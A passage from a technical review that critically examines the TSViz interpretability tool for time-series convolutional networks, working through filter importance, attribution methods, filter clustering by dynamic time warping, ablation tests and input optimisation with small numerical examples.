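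Under either version, doubling a filter and halving the weights after it halves the filter's importance, even though no prediction changes. In the example, the kernel −2, 2 with dense weights 0.25, 1 and 0.5 still gives an output of 6, but the importance falls from 3.5 to 1.75. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. Gradients with respect to the input, and therefore the saliency map of the output, satisfy this condition, but filter importance can't because it depends on how the network divides a product of weights between two layers.

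### Saturation

Siddiqui and colleagues prove that both scores vanish when a classifier is completely certain. With a sigmoid output, the chain rule gives

∂*p*/∂*x* = *p*(1 − *p*) × ∂*z*/∂*x*

where *z* is the total that goes into the sigmoid and *p* is the probability that comes out. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. In the worked example, *z* is 6 and *p* is about 0.998, so the gradient shrinks from 0, −2, 2, 0 to roughly 0, −0.005, 0.005, 0.

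For one input to a network with a single sigmoid output, such as the anomaly detector, this factor multiplies every score equally. Rescaling cancels it, and the saliency map is 0, 1, 1, 0 as before. This fails when the computer rounds the factor to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, *p* becomes exactly 1 once *z* exceeds about 17. All gradients are then 0, and rescaling divides 0 by 0. Numbers near 0 are stored more finely than numbers near 1, so for negative *z* the gradient stays nonzero until *z* is about −90. The detector's output is the probability of an anomaly, so the scores fail first on the most obvious anomalies.

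Averaging over a dataset makes the factor matter again well before that point. A sequence with *p* = 0.5 gets about 250 times the weight of one with *p* = 0.999, so the average mostly reflects sequences that the network classifies with low confidence. Siddiqui and colleagues report dataset averages only for the traffic forecaster, which has no sigmoid, so their results do not show this effect.

Their remedy for networks with several classes is to divide all class totals by a softmax temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They advise keeping *T* very close to 1, since a larger *T* also shrinks the gradients. But a value that close helps only in borderline cases. If two class totals differ by 20, *T* = 1.1 reduces the difference to about 18, and the larger probability still rounds to 1.

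A simpler remedy is to take the gradient of *z* instead of *p*. For a single sigmoid output, this removes the factor and changes nothing else. With several classes, the choice also affects which time steps appear important. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that adding the same amount to every class total leaves all probabilities unchanged. Suppose a high reading at step 12 raises the totals for "normal", "worn" and "broken" by 5 each. The gradient of the "broken" total marks step 12 as important, but the gradient of the probability is 0 there because the step has no effect on the classification.

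The gradient of a class probability compares that class with its competitors. *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k* and *g*ₖ the gradient of its total:

∂*p*꜀/∂*x* = *p*꜀ × Σₖ *p*ₖ (*g*꜀ − *g*ₖ)

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for a type of heat map discussed below. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the comparison with the runner-up has nine times the weight of the comparison with the third class. The display then mainly shows what separates the predicted class from the runner-up, and rescaling cannot turn it into the gradient of the class total. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but make an exception for methods whose gradients tend to vanish, a group that includes the TSViz scores. They also tried the logarithm of the probability on image networks and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference.

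### Removing filters from the forecaster

To check whether filter importance reflects what the network uses, Siddiqui and colleagues averaged each filter's importance over the forecaster's training set. They then set the weights of either the least or the most important filter in each convolutional layer to zero and measured the error again without retraining. The intact network had a mean squared error of 0.001608.

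| Layer | Error without the least important filter | Change | Error without the most important filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001609 | +0.05% | 0.005172 | +222% |
| 2 | 0.001608 | 0% | 0.007728 | +381% |
| 3 | 0.001608 | 0% | 0.130290 | +8,002% |

The score clearly separates the two extremes. Squaring exaggerates the last figure, since the mean absolute error rose about eightfold, from 0.030 to 0.248. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the layer-to-layer growth to later filters affecting the output more directly.

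They also note that removing a filter lowers the expected value of the output. If a filter normally adds about 0.3 to every forecast, setting it to zero makes every forecast about 0.3 too low, even if the filter's response never varies with the input. Replacing the activation map with its average over the dataset would keep the forecasts at their usual level and measure only what the filter's variation contributes. In layer 3, an offset cannot fully explain the error, because a constant offset of 0.248 would give a squared error of about 0.06, less than half of what they measured.

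The test provides little evidence about the filters in between. Nobody removed filters at random, so a reader can't tell whether 222% is exceptional for the first layer or typical of any active filter. The figures for the least important filters are also easy to achieve if some filters are idle on nearly every input, because any score that recognises idle filters would rank those lowest. Removing every filter in turn would show whether a filter in the middle of the ranking matters more than one near the bottom. Repeating this on several networks trained from different random weights would show whether the result is specific to one training run. These gaps matter because TSViz can hide filters below a chosen percentile of importance.

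Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues call the influence a reliable indicator. But the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the activation map, so it may not match the effect of removal, which is a large change.

### When gradient size and ablation disagree

Suppose one filter has a gradient of 2 and an activation of 0.1 at a single position, while another has a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 4. Filter importance is four times higher for the first filter. If the output changes in proportion to the activation, setting the first filter to zero lowers the output by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the second filter scores ten times higher under ablation.

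Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, turn this product into a score. They approximate the network's error as linear near the current activation *a*, so setting the activation to 0 changes the error by about −*a* times the gradient. For a whole activation map, they average the products over all positions, take the absolute value and then average over examples. Doubling a filter's output and halving the weights applied to it leaves this score unchanged, because the gradient halves as the activation doubles.

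One study compared several scores with actual ablation on image networks, removing one filter at a time and ranking the filters by the absolute change in error. Within layers, the rank correlation between gradient times activation and ablation was 0.58 to 0.81, depending on the network and dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.09 to 0.65 for average activation alone and 0.0 for a random ranking. For one network trained on bird photographs, the agreement fell from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth.

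The scores did not include the plain gradient, so these figures do not show how well filter importance would have done. Molchanov and colleagues also use the gradient of the error, whereas TSViz uses the gradient of the output. For a squared error, the error gradient equals the output gradient multiplied by twice the forecasting mistake, so it gives most weight to series that the network forecasts badly. Computing it also requires the correct answer, which an analyst usually doesn't have when inspecting a new series.

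Comparing filters from different layers is even harder. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked the filters from all layers together, the correlation dropped to between 0.02 and 0.37. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78. Filter importance in TSViz has the same problem because it is a sum over positions, which tends to be larger for longer maps, and pooling shortens the maps in later layers.

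The straight-line estimate also fails under saturation. In the worked example with a sigmoid, removing the only filter lowers the probability from about 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of almost 0.5, but gradient times activation predicts a drop of 0.015. When applied to the total before the sigmoid, it predicts the drop of 6 exactly.

For networks as small as those in TSViz, an analyst may not need to estimate each filter's effect. Molchanov and colleagues think full ablation takes too much computation for an image network with 4,224 filters. The TSViz anomaly detector has only 112, so an analyst could measure each filter's effect directly with 112 extra runs per sequence.

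### Pruning followed by retraining

Siddiqui and colleagues also used filter importance to shrink the forecaster. Within each convolutional layer, they removed the least important filters first and continued until only one was left, retraining the network for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) after each step. They treated this pruning as a sanity check of the importance scores and plotted the test error against the number of filters removed.

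Removing a filter is a weak test of its importance score if the network is then retrained, because the remaining filters can learn to replace the missing one. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed 25% to 50% of the filters of image networks at random. After retraining, these networks performed as well as those pruned with the best available scores. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) argues that a good score should also keep the initial drop in performance small and allow quick recovery with little data. Random pruning was comparable to score-based pruning on these measures too.

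Molchanov and colleagues did find that pruning by score had an advantage over random pruning on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The advantage was 1 to 10 percentage points for the same number of removed filters, but only 0 to 4 for the same amount of computation. It therefore seems to vary with the set-up, and a pruning curve for the traffic forecaster means little without a random-pruning curve for comparison. A filter with a near-duplicate in the same layer is particularly hard to score, because the intact network may rely on it heavily even though removing it and retraining may hardly change the error.

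### Why gradients are unstable

Siddiqui and colleagues concede that noise makes their gradient-based explanations unstable. They write that second-order methods, which also account for the output's curvature, could help but would produce results that are much harder to understand.

The worked example shows how the instability arises. If the second value of 2, 2, 5, 2 rises to 2.01, the kernel's first sum rises from 0 to 0.01, and the ReLU starts to pass a gradient at that position. The output only falls from 6 to 5.985, but the saliency map changes from 0, 2, 2, 0 to 0.5, 1.5, 2, 0, which rescales to 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0. The first time step, which scored 0 before, now scores a quarter of the maximum. Sensor data often has flat stretches, where a little noise can repeatedly switch filters on and off in this way. Max-pooling has a similar effect when two neighbouring values are almost equal,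 because the whole gradient goes to the larger one.

A time step may also be too small a unit to score. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAIL* that scores per time step are noisy and unstable partly because meaningful patterns in a series extend over many samples. Their method scores regions that experts already use, such as the P-wave and the QRS complex in an electrocardiogram, and can score a patient's age or sex on the same scale. The method requires a field with established names for its regions, which internet traffic lacks.

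### Other ways to score a time step

Other attribution methods approximate the effect of removing a value more closely than the plain gradient does, and they differ in what they substitute for that value. The table shows results from several of them on the worked example. For occlusion, which overwrites one value at a time and reruns the network, it lists the resulting drop in the output.

| Method | Step 1 (value 2) | Step 2 (value 2) | Step 3 (value 5) | Step 4 (value 2) |
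|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a series of 0s | 0 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a series of 2s | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Occlusion with 0 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Occlusion with 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the value at that step. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. For a ReLU network without biases, the products add up exactly to the output, here −4 + 10 = 6. Rojat and colleagues list TSViz among the tools that use this method, but the TSViz equations contain only the absolute gradient.

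*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of the change in output when an input is set to zero. The estimate can be poor. For the third step it is 10, but occlusion with 0 lowers the output by only 4. Zero is also an arbitrary reference in many series. The kernel −1, 1 ignores the overall level, so the network gives the same output for 102, 102, 105, 102, but the scores become −204 and 210. Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin would have this kind of effect. Subtracting the mean from each channel first makes zero the average reading, but a step with an average reading then always scores 0, even if the network relies on it.

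**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, make the reference an explicit choice, called the baseline. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline *b* to the real input *x* and averages the gradient along the way:

score of *x*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − *b*ₜ) × average of ∂output/∂*x*ₜ along the line

Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show the advantage over the plain gradient with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, the gradient is 0. Its average between the baseline, *x* = 0, and *x* = 2 is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the full rise. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, which take little computing time for a small network.

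The usual baseline for a photograph is a black image. *TIMING* (2025) gives zero as the typical choice for series, and *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the baseline as the absence of signal. Whether a flat line at zero means "nothing happened" depends on the sensor. In the example, a baseline of 0s gives the step before the spike a score of −4, while a baseline of 2s attributes the whole score to the spike. Both results are valid because each explains the difference from a different baseline series.

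*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) runs integrated gradients from both a zero baseline and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The noise keeps the general statistics of a brain recording but not its temporal structure. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest choosing a baseline by asking what difference one wants to measure. For a machine, the baseline might then be a recording of normal operation.

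Averaging along a line does not help when input channels depend on each other, as the traffic and its derivative do in the forecaster. Suppose a network subtracts the actual step-to-step change of the traffic from the derivative channel, multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to the forecast. This adds 0 on real data, but it raises the gradient with respect to the derivative channel by 3, because the gradient measures the effect of changing one channel while the other stays fixed. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests a model with such a variable. Plain saliency, integrated gradients and two variants of them all gave the variable a non-zero score, although it had no effect on the output for any realistic input. The same doubt applies to the TSViz finding that most of the forecaster's filters respond strongly to the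 traffic and less to its derivative.

**Class activation maps** don't need gradients, but they require a network that averages each activation map of its last convolutional layer into one number before the dense layer. The score for a class at one position is the sum of all activations there, each multiplied by the dense weight from its filter to that class (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022, *dCAM*). If a filter for upward jumps has the map 0, 3, 0 and weight 1, and a filter for downward jumps has the map 0, 0, 3 and weight −0.5, the class activation map is 0, 3, −1.5. The map keeps the sign, so evidence against the class stays visible. Each score summarises a whole receptive field, so it locates the evidence only roughly.

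The TSViz networks, as described, have no such averaging layer. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other architectures by weighting each map by its average gradient. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to one-dimensional convolutions. The average can mislead when the dense layer has a separate weight for each position. If the gradients at two positions are 2 and −2, they average to 0, and the filter adds nothing to the display even if it strongly affects the output.

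A class activation map also gives only one score per time step for all input channels together. Boniol and colleagues show this with recordings of badminton strokes from six motion-sensor channels, where the map highlights the same time window in every channel. For the anomaly detector, such a map could locate a spike but not show whether it was in the torque or the temperature. Sliding kernels over each channel separately gives one map per channel, but the network then cannot detect patterns that involve several channels. Their method, dCAM, presents the channels to the network in many different orders and combines the resulting maps into a score for each channel and time step. It needs a modified architecture, so an analyst who wants to inspect an existing network has to train a new one.

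**Occlusion** works with any architecture and needs no gradients, but it requires one run of the network for each change to the input. Scoring each value of a sequence in the anomaly data takes 50 × 3 = 150 runs. Again, it is difficult to choose what should replace the removed values. In the table, overwriting the first step with 0 raises the output from 6 to 7 because it creates a jump from 0 to 2, which the filter responds to. Menadjiev and colleagues report that the choice between a flat line, noise and other substitutes often dominates the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the output may change simply because the network never saw anything like the altered input in training.

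Occlusion can also miss evidence that occurs twice. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so both appear irrelevant. An anomalous sequence with two spikes could cause the same problem if either spike is enough for the detector to report an anomaly. Removing both at once would reveal their effect, but 150 values form 11,175 pairs, and the analyst does not know in advance how many values to remove together.

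## Grouping filters that respond alike

Filters in the same layer can respond to similar patterns, so TSViz groups those with similar activation maps. Siddiqui and colleagues give two reasons for this. Showing only the most salient filters from each group leaves an analyst with fewer plots to read, and the number of groups indicates how diverse the layer's filters are. If 32 filters fall into five groups, for example, training seems to have produced many near-copies.

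Both uses assume that filters with similar activation maps capture the same concept. How safe that assumption is depends on how the software measures similarity.

### Comparing two activation maps

Euclidean distance compares two maps step by step. The maps 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 differ by 1 at two steps, so their distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, although each contains the same single spike. Siddiqui and colleagues want to ignore such shifts, for instance when one filter fires at the start of a peak and another at its end. They use dynamic time warping (DTW), which can stretch either map in time before comparing values. For maps *a* and *b*, the software fills in a table with this rule:

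DTW[*i*, *j*] = |*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| + min(DTW[*i* − 1, *j*], DTW[*i*, *j* − 1], DTW[*i* − 1, *j* − 1])

Each cell contains the lowest total cost of matching the first *i* values of *a* with the first *j* values of *b*. The three options in the minimum correspond to moving one step forward in *a*, in *b* or in both. The table for the two example maps has *a* down the side and *b* along the top:

| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
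|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right cell gives the DTW distance, which is 0 here. The best alignment matches the first 0 of *a* with the first two 0s of *b*, the spike with the spike, and the last two 0s of *a* with the last 0 of *b*.

The DTW formula doesn't limit the shift. In maps of 50 values, a spike at step 5 and an equally high spike at step 45 are also 0 apart, although this shift is much larger than the gap between the start and end of one peak. DTW ignores duration too, so 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0 have distance 0. But it must match the first values with each other and the last values with each other, so the maps 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 are 1 apart.

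Siddiqui and colleagues write that they care about the activation pattern and not its magnitude, but their formula depends on magnitude too. For example, the maps 0, 1, 0 and 0, 5, 0 are 4 apart, because the 5 must be matched to a value in the other map and the closest is 1. Rescaling the maps first would prevent this, but the published procedure doesn't include that step.

### From distances to groups

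The most common clustering method, k-means, assigns each item to the nearest of several group averages and then recomputes the averages. Siddiqui and colleagues rejected it because it gave unreliable results or failed to converge when combined with DTW. One likely cause is the blurring that also affects the group means in CPHAP. The DTW distance between the two example maps is 0, but their average, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, is at a distance of 1 from each of them, as is a map of zeros.

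TSViz uses hierarchical clustering instead, which needs only the distances between pairs of maps. Every filter starts as its own group, and the software repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. Four filters applied to the series 2, 2, 5, 2, 2 are enough to show the procedure:

| Filter | Kernel | Bias | Activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | −1, 1 | 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Fall | 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |
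| Weak rise | −⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Idle | −1, 1 | −10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

1. Rise and fall are 0 apart, so they merge first.
2. The smallest remaining distance is 1, between weak rise and idle, so these merge next.
3. To compare groups with several members, TSViz uses complete linkage, which takes the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. For the two pairs this is 3, the distance between rise and idle, and they merge at that distance.

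The result is a tree whose vertical axis shows the distance at which groups merged. Cutting the tree at a height of 2 gives two groups, and cutting it at 0.5 gives three. The user can cut it anywhere, but TSViz suggests a starting point with the silhouette score. For each filter, *u* is the mean distance to the other members of its group and *v* is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group:

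silhouette = (*v* − *u*) / max(*u*, *v*)

A value near 1 means that the filter fits its group well, and a negative value means that it lies closer to another group. By convention, a filter alone in its group scores 0. In the example, the average over all filters is 0.79 for two groups and 0.5 for three, so TSViz would start with two groups.

Siddiqui and colleagues compute the silhouette score for every possible number of groups except one group for the whole layer and one group per filter. The initial number of groups therefore cannot show that all the filters are alike or that no two are, which weakens it as a measure of diversity. They illustrate the method on the second layer of the anomaly detector and judge from the plotted groups that it did a reasonable job.

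In the four-filter example, the chosen groups are nearly the opposite of what an analyst would want. The weak rise filter's output is exactly a third of the rise filter's on every input, so one could remove it and increase the next layer's weights on the rise filter to compensate. The software instead groups it with the idle filter because both maps have low values. It also groups the rise and fall filters together, although they detect opposite changes. If the display shows only one filter from that group, the analyst may see the rise filter and never learn that the layer also detects falls.

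### How later layers use the timing

DTW ignores timing, which matters when a later layer can weight each position in the maps differently, as the final dense layer can in the TSViz networks. If that layer applies the weights 0, 2, −2, 0 to both the rise and fall maps, the rise filter adds 6 to the output and the fall filter subtracts 6, even though the DTW distance between their maps is 0.

Other classifiers average each map over time before the dense layer, and Ali Ismail Fawaz gives FCN (the fully convolutional network of Wang and colleagues), ResNet and Inception as examples. The rise and fall maps both average 0.75, so averaging removes the difference in their timing. Duration still matters, since 0, 1, 0, 0 averages 0.25 and 0, 1, 1, 0 averages 0.5. Only max-pooling over the whole length guarantees that two maps with a DTW distance of 0 pass on the same number.

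Timing also matters in the earlier layers of all these networks, because the next layer's kernels combine maps at neighbouring positions. A second-layer filter for narrow spikes must detect a rise followed directly by a fall, which it could not do from two copies of the rise map.

The groups can also change from one input to the next, because Siddiqui and colleagues describe each filter by a single activation map. On the series 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, which rises and stays up, the fall filter outputs only zeros. TSViz would then group fall, weak rise and idle together and put rise in its own group. A sequence with a lone spike, the kind of anomaly in the TSViz data, is therefore a poor input for distinguishing filters that detect rises from those that detect falls.

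To correct the grouping in this example, the software could divide each filter's maps by the largest value that filter reaches in the dataset, then add up the DTW distances over many series. Maps from filters that never fire would stay at zero. The distance between the rise and weak rise filters would be 0 on every series, while the rise and fall filters would differ if any series contained a step.

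### Maps of kernels

Clustering kernels instead of activation maps avoids dependence on a particular input. Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Foundation Models for Time Series Classification with a PreText Task*, plotted first-layer kernels as points on a plane to see how pre-training changes them. They used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which converts the distances between kernels into probabilities that are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs. It then moves points on the plane, usually from random starting positions, until the distances between them give similar probabilities. Nearby points usually represent similar kernels, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between distant ones mean little.

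The team measured distances between kernels with dynamic time warping (DTW) because they do not consider a shifted kernel to be a new one. All the networks used the H-Inception architecture. The baseline started from random weights and trained on a single dataset. For the pre-trained network, the team trained the first half of H-Inception to recognise which of several electrocardiogram (ECG) datasets a series came from. For the fine-tuned network, they added new layers to the pre-trained one and continued training it to classify series from one of those datasets.

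On ECG200, which has only 100 training series, the kernels of the three networks shared almost no area of the map. On NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1, a set of fetal ECGs with 1,800 training series, many areas overlapped, although the pre-trained and fine-tuned kernels also occupied some new ones. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that pre-training leads to different kernels, and that networks with plenty of data mostly refine existing knowledge.

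The maps are better evidence that the kernels differ than of why they differ. Two baselines that start from different random weights might also end up far apart, but the analysis doesn't compare any. With only two datasets, the contrast could also come from something other than size, such as the shape of the recordings. The difference between the kernels had little effect on accuracy. Across the seven ECG datasets, pre-training improved accuracy on three, made no difference on two and reduced it on two, with an average gain of 0.12 percentage points.

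Ali Ismail Fawaz's thesis uses similar maps to justify hand-designed kernels. In a map of first-layer kernels from networks trained on four ECG datasets, many kernels from different datasets coincided, which suggested that networks keep relearning the same basic shapes. He therefore designed fixed kernels for rises, falls and peaks. He also searched the 128 first-layer kernels of an FCN trained on another ECG dataset, CinCECGTorso, for the one closest to his rise kernel of width 8. It was a weighted version of the rise kernel, but its beginning looked more like the peak kernel.

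He then built H-FCN, which adds the fixed kernels to an FCN with half the usual number of learned filters. On the CricketY dataset, the map of H-FCN's 64 learned kernels had gaps where the fixed rise and fall kernels lay, while the original network had kernels there. He infers that H-FCN no longer needed to learn rise and fall kernels. That is plausible, but a map of 64 kernels has more gaps than a map of the original 128, and he does not report how many gaps to expect by chance.

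The distance measure is also questionable for these kernels. The width-8 rise kernel alternates −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, and the fall kernel has the opposite signs. Their weight-by-weight differences total 16, but DTW reduces this to 4 by shifting one kernel by a step, even though the two kernels detect opposite trends. The thesis also normalises learned kernels by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in strength, but it also makes the kernels (3, 4) and (−1, 1) identical, as does the rescaling in Wang and colleagues' square pictures.

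H-FCN was significantly more accurate than FCN over 128 datasets, with 77,440 parameters instead of 264,704. This shows that a network can do well with fewer learned filters if it trains that way from the start, but not which filters in a trained FCN are interchangeable. The comparison also lacks an FCN with half the filters and no fixed kernels, so the original may have been larger than necessary.

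### Do similar activations mean redundancy?

Siddiqui and colleagues report that many filters in their networks had very similar activation patterns and fell into the same group, which they interpret as a lack of diversity. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) makes a similar inference about language models, treating a high absolute correlation between two neurons' activations as a sign that the neurons are redundant. It computes the correlation *r* for every pair of neurons over all the words in the data, then clusters the neurons hierarchically, using 1 − |*r*| as the distance.

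This distance handles the four-filter example better than DTW. On the series 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, rise and weak rise have a correlation of 1, so their distance is 0. Rise and fall have a correlation of −⅓ and a distance of about 0.67. The idle filter needs separate treatment because a constant map has no defined correlation. The result also depends on using the maps after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, rise and fall are exact opposites with a correlation of −1, so taking the absolute value would give them a distance of 0.

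Even a perfect correlation on the available data is only indirect evidence that one filter can replace another. Testing this requires changing the filters and rerunning the network. Removing only one filter may leave the output unchanged because its duplicate can compensate, as the second spike can when the first is occluded. Showing that each filter backs up the other requires joint ablation, which removes both at once.

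Joint ablation does not detect every duplicate. If two copies each add 1 to an output that has no ceiling, removing one lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the effects add up as they would for two unrelated filters. A substitution test would help. The software feeds one filter's map to the next layer in place of the other's, rescaled if necessary, and checks over many inputs whether the predictions stay the same. Weak rise would pass as a substitute for rise, but substituting fall would change the prediction on the first series with a step.

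The TSViz experiments include neither test. Siddiqui and colleagues removed filters in order of importance, never by group. A simple check would have been to keep one filter from each group and compare the error with that from keeping the same number of randomly chosen filters. The anomaly detector's 112 filters form 6,216 possible pairs, few enough to ablate every pair on a sample of sequences.

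Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed whole groups of filters, though from image networks. They clustered the filters by their weights or by correlated activations, set all the weights into and out of each group to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with 19 random groups of equal size from the same layer. The table shows the results for activation-based groups they formed layer by layer.

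| Network | Evidence of unusually important groups (0.98 = chance) | Average importance relative to random groups (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 1.46 | 0.94 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.56 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.31 | 0.98 |

The middle column shows that some groups ranked among the most damaging to remove, and that this happened more often than chance would explain. The last column shows that the average group was about as important as a random one, except in VGG-16, where it was clearly more important. Clustering therefore found some important groups, but group membership is a weak indicator of a typical filter's importance.

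These results also do not show whether the filters in a group are interchangeable. Accuracy can drop sharply after removing either a group of duplicates or a rise filter and a fall filter that together detect spikes. The method would group such a pair because Hod and colleagues sum each filter's absolute activations before the ReLU, and without a bias these sums are always equal for opposite kernels.

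### How stable the groups are

Hierarchical clustering produces the same groups each time from the same distances, except when there are ties. The groups vary with the choice of input, the similarity measure and the training of the network.

The measure can greatly affect the clusters. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) finds that the neurons most active for a class of images form different clusters from the neurons most selective for that class. Hod and colleagues, however, found no clear difference in how often clustering by weights and clustering by activations found important groups. Their conclusions also held in the smaller networks when they formed 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16, although individual filters may still have changed groups.

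*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) comes closer to testing whether groups recur across trials. It clusters small sets of neighbouring neurons by how a robot's control network behaves without them. Six clusters gave the highest silhouette score, and each contained sets from at least four of the five trials. Removing sets from the same cluster shifted the network's output in a consistent direction. But the silhouette score was only 0.309, so the clusters were not well separated, and the neurons may vary more continuously than a division into six types suggests.

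t-SNE adds its own variation, since changing the random start or the perplexity (roughly how many neighbours count for each point) can move whole clusters. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report neither setting when describing the ECG maps, so a reader cannot tell whether the lack of overlap on ECG200 would recur in another run. Drawing the map several times would show whether it does, and comparing the original DTW distances between the networks' kernels would avoid the problem.

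An analyst could repeat TSViz's clustering on a few hundred sequences and count how often each pair of filters is in the same group. With rescaled maps, the rise and weak rise filters would stay together on every sequence that activates them, while the rise and fall filters would separate whenever a sequence contained a step.

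## Optimising an input

All the displays so far start from a recorded or simulated series. If none of those series triggers a particular response, the analyst never sees that response. Input optimisation lets the analyst construct a series instead. The software keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input in small gradient steps until the network gives a chosen response.

### Reaching a target or maximising a score

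One use of this is to reach a target output. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output for the input *x*, *y* is the target and *L* is the loss (the measure of error used in training), the software looks for

*x*\* = the *x* that makes *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) as small as possible

by repeating the update

*x* ← *x* − α × ∂*L*/∂*x*

where α is the step size. Training applies the same rule to the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues call this procedure inverse optimisation, because it searches for the input that belongs to a given output.

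The example network outputs 6 for the series 2, 2, 5, 2. Suppose the target is 10 and the loss is the squared error. The gradient of the loss is 2 × (6 − 10) times the output's gradient of 0, −2, 2, 0, which is 0, 16, −16, 0. With a step size of 0.01, the first step changes the series to 2, 1.84, 5.16, 2 and raises the output to 6.64. Each further step removes 16% of the remaining error, and the series approaches 2, 1, 6, 2, for which the output is 10. The series 2, 2, 7, 2 and 2, 2, 2, 12 also give 10, but they are further from the starting point, so the result depends on the starting series as well as the network.

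Activation maximisation has no target. It makes a chosen quantity *a* as large as possible by moving up its gradient:

*x* ← *x* + α × ∂*a*/∂*x*

The quantity can be a class total, a single value in a filter's activation map, or the sum or average of the whole map. This rule has no stopping condition. On the example network, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 produce the series 2, −18, 25, 2 and an output of 86, and another 1,000 steps would make the spike larger.

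For a classifier with a sigmoid output, the two procedures are nearly equivalent. The output never quite reaches the target probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as long as the class total rises. However, the steps become smaller as the current probability *p* approaches 1, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − *p*.

An input optimised to show what a filter detects depends on which part of the filter's activation map the software maximises. For the kernel (−1, 1) and a series that rises throughout, the sum of the map depends only on the first and last input values, so maximising the sum only moves those two values apart. Maximising a single position instead lowers one value and raises the next, which reproduces the kernel.

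### The two TSViz runs

Siddiqui and colleagues ran inverse optimisation once on each of their networks, starting from a series of noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the anomaly detector, they took 1,000 steps of size 0.01.

The detector gave the noise an 8.34% probability of being anomalous. After the last step, the probability was 99.88%, so the total before the sigmoid had risen from about −2.4 to 6.7. The optimised series contained isolated spikes like the point anomalies in the training data. The pressure channel, which had no anomalies in the training data, changed only slightly.

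Siddiqui and colleagues optimised an input to the traffic forecaster so that its output would match the output for another series. The forecast moved from −0.499 to −0.957, but they don't state the target value, so readers can't tell how close it came. Most of the change to the input was in the derivative channel, which the saliency maps had made look unimportant.

The two findings need not conflict. Gradient descent moves each value in proportion to its gradient, so the output must have been more sensitive to the derivative channel during the run. A saliency map for a single filter does not show how that filter's response combines with those of other filters. Suppose one filter computes 3 × traffic + derivative, another computes −3 × traffic + derivative, and the network adds the two. Each filter is three times as sensitive to the traffic as to the derivative, but the traffic cancels in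 the sum, so the output depends only on the derivative. The forecaster may also behave differently on noise than on the real traffic for which the researchers computed saliency.

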